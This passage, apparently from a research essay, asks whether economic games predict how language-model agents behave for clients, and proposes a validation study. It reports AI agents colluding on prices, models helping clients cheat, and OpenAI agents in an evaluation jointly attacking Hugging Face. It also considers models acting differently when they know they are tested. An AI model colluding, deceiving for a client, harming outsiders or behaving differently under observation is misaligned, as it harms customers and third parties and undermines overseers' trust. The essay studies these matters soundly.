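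A single score for prosocial behaviour is a poor way to choose an agent, because an agent's loyalty to its client can differ from its honesty towards others. An agent can bargain hard for a client and still tell the supplier the truth. It can also give away the client's money and lie to the supplier about delivery dates. Researchers would need to measure loyalty and honesty separately, in tests where the money clearly belongs to the client.

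People may choose agents that are more selfish or dishonest than outsiders would prefer. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could pick someone to play a version of the dictator game for them. They tended to pick those who would give least. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports, they preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

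Levitt and List's concern about who takes part in an experiment therefore applies to models in a new form. The models researchers test may not be the ones clients select, or clients may select the same models but instruct them differently. This pressure isn't universal. The study that describes Hamman's experiment found, as its title indicates, that delegation made people more prosocial in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss.

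People don't seem to punish the other party to a deal for choosing to delegate to a model. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants responded somewhat worse to ChatGPT's decisions than to a person's, but they behaved about equally well whether the other person had chosen to let ChatGPT decide or chance had given it the decision (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour).

### Cooperation with whom

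A high cooperation rate can be harmful in a market, where cooperation between sellers affects customers, even though it seems good in a two-player game, where nobody else is affected. Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, they earn 3 each. If both charge the low price, they earn 1 each. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. These are the payoffs of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, and "cooperation" here means keeping prices high at the customers' expense, which competition law exists to prevent.

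A model that cooperates reliably with other agents could be a worse pricing agent for the public than one that always defects, because cooperation between sellers can be collusion. Araujo and Uhlig cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showing that language models can collude. There are also cases involving older pricing software. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm that unlawfully fixed prices, and the Max Planck Institute describes German petrol stations whose algorithms appeared to move prices in step with nearby competitors. A market simulation that scored agents only on how well they cooperated with one another would rate collusion as a success, so it would also have to measure what customers pay.

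Cooperation between agents can do more direct harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an agent in METR's investigation that eventually carried out an experiment that would end its own run, after other agents repeatedly urged it to. That choice was prosocial in the sense used for the games, but it benefited a group that was attacking an outsider.

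### Students or professionals

Most human baselines for economic games come from students or online workers who play anonymously for small sums. A model that does better than the median participant has not met a demanding standard, since clients expect much more of someone they pay to look after their money. In one of Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's trust games, every participant acted as a trustee who had received a 5-pound investment, tripled to 15 pounds, and nearly half returned nothing.

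The same problem arises with the human agents in the cheating experiments, who hid a client's whole income in 26 per cent of the cases where the client wanted it. A model that did so at the same rate would pass a comparison with people, even though an accountant who behaved this way would be committing fraud in about a quarter of such cases.

A good professional may look less generous than the median student in sharing games and far more honest in games with messages, so a professional standard isn't simply a stricter version of the student one. For example, a lawyer who gave the other side half of a settlement because equal splits seem fair would be failing the client, even though the same split would count as generous in a dictator game. Averaging generosity and honesty into one score to judge whether a model is "better than people" would hide this difference.

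For some questions, ordinary people are still the right comparison. If clients would otherwise do the job themselves, comparing the agent's conduct with theirs shows whether delegation makes matters better or worse. By that test, the models in the die-roll experiments did badly when clients asked them to cheat, since 95 per cent of people who reported their own rolls did so honestly. That figure probably overstates people's honesty a little, because participants saw the rolls on the researchers' screen, and people tend to be more honest when a roll isn't fully private.

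The number of decisions matters too, because one model may serve millions of people, while a dishonest adviser harms only their own clients. A model that refused 99 out of 100 dishonest requests would still carry out 10,000 of every million. A professional standard for models therefore has to set a limit on rare failures, which an average over 30 or even 300 game sessions cannot measure.

### A study that could test the prediction

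Affonso's data cover 25 models but consist entirely of games. A validation study could give the same models a set of agentic tasks and check whether the two sets of results agree. The human evidence suggests matching each game with a task that poses a similar conflict, for example:

| Game | Task for the agent | What the researchers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum game, played for a client | Buy equipment from a supplier within a budget | Share of the possible savings that the client keeps |
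| Sender-receiver game | Answer a customer who asks about a product with a known fault | False or misleading statements |
| Public-goods game | Share limited computing time with other firms' agents | Use beyond the agreed share |
| Die-roll reports for a client | Prepare accounts for a client who wants to hide income | Whether the accounts are accurate |

The researchers would use several wordings of each game and the same reasoning settings throughout. They would make the tasks look like ordinary work, then tell the model in a random half of the runs that it is taking part in a test. If the model behaved differently in those runs, they would know that recognising a test affects its behaviour. They would also have to name the main comparisons in advance, because comparing eight game scores with six task scores, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did, gives 48 chances to find a correlation that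 isn't real.

The main difficulty is the number of models. With *n* independent models, a correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds

*t* ÷ √(*n* − 2 + *t*²),

where *t* is the critical value from a standard statistical table. For 25 models, *t* is 2.07 and the correlation must exceed about 0.40. But models from the same developer share much of their training, so they are not independent. If the seven developers are the real units, *t* is 2.57 and the threshold rises to about 0.75. The appropriate figure lies somewhere between the two, because models from one developer can also differ a great deal, as OpenAI's do.

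For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of passing these thresholds, the true correlation would have to be higher still, at about 0.53 with 25 independent models and about 0.88 with seven. Detecting a correlation as weak as the human average of 0.14 would take about 400 independent models. A study of 25 models that found no relationship would therefore rule out only a strong one. Studies of people have rarely found a strong relationship except when the game was nearly a copy of the situation it was meant to predict.

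Researchers would also need to check a significant correlation against simpler predictors, such as the developer's name or a general capability score. If these predicted conduct just as well, the games would add no predictive value. More capable models might do better in the tasks and play differently in the games for reasons unrelated to kindness. Comparing successive versions from one developer would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games, so if games predict agentic conduct, the newer version should also treat other firms' agents worse.

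An experiment on a single model would avoid the shortage of models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B more or less generous by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. Researchers could steer an open model the same way while it buys equipment for a client, and compare hundreds of runs at each setting. If the steered model gave more in the dictator game but paid the supplier the same price, that would be evidence against generosity carrying over from games to agent tasks. If it also paid the supplier more, the two behaviours would share a cause, and the client would be paying for the model's generosity. Llama 3.1 8B is probably too weak for long tasks, so the experiment would need a larger open model and a steering vector made for it.
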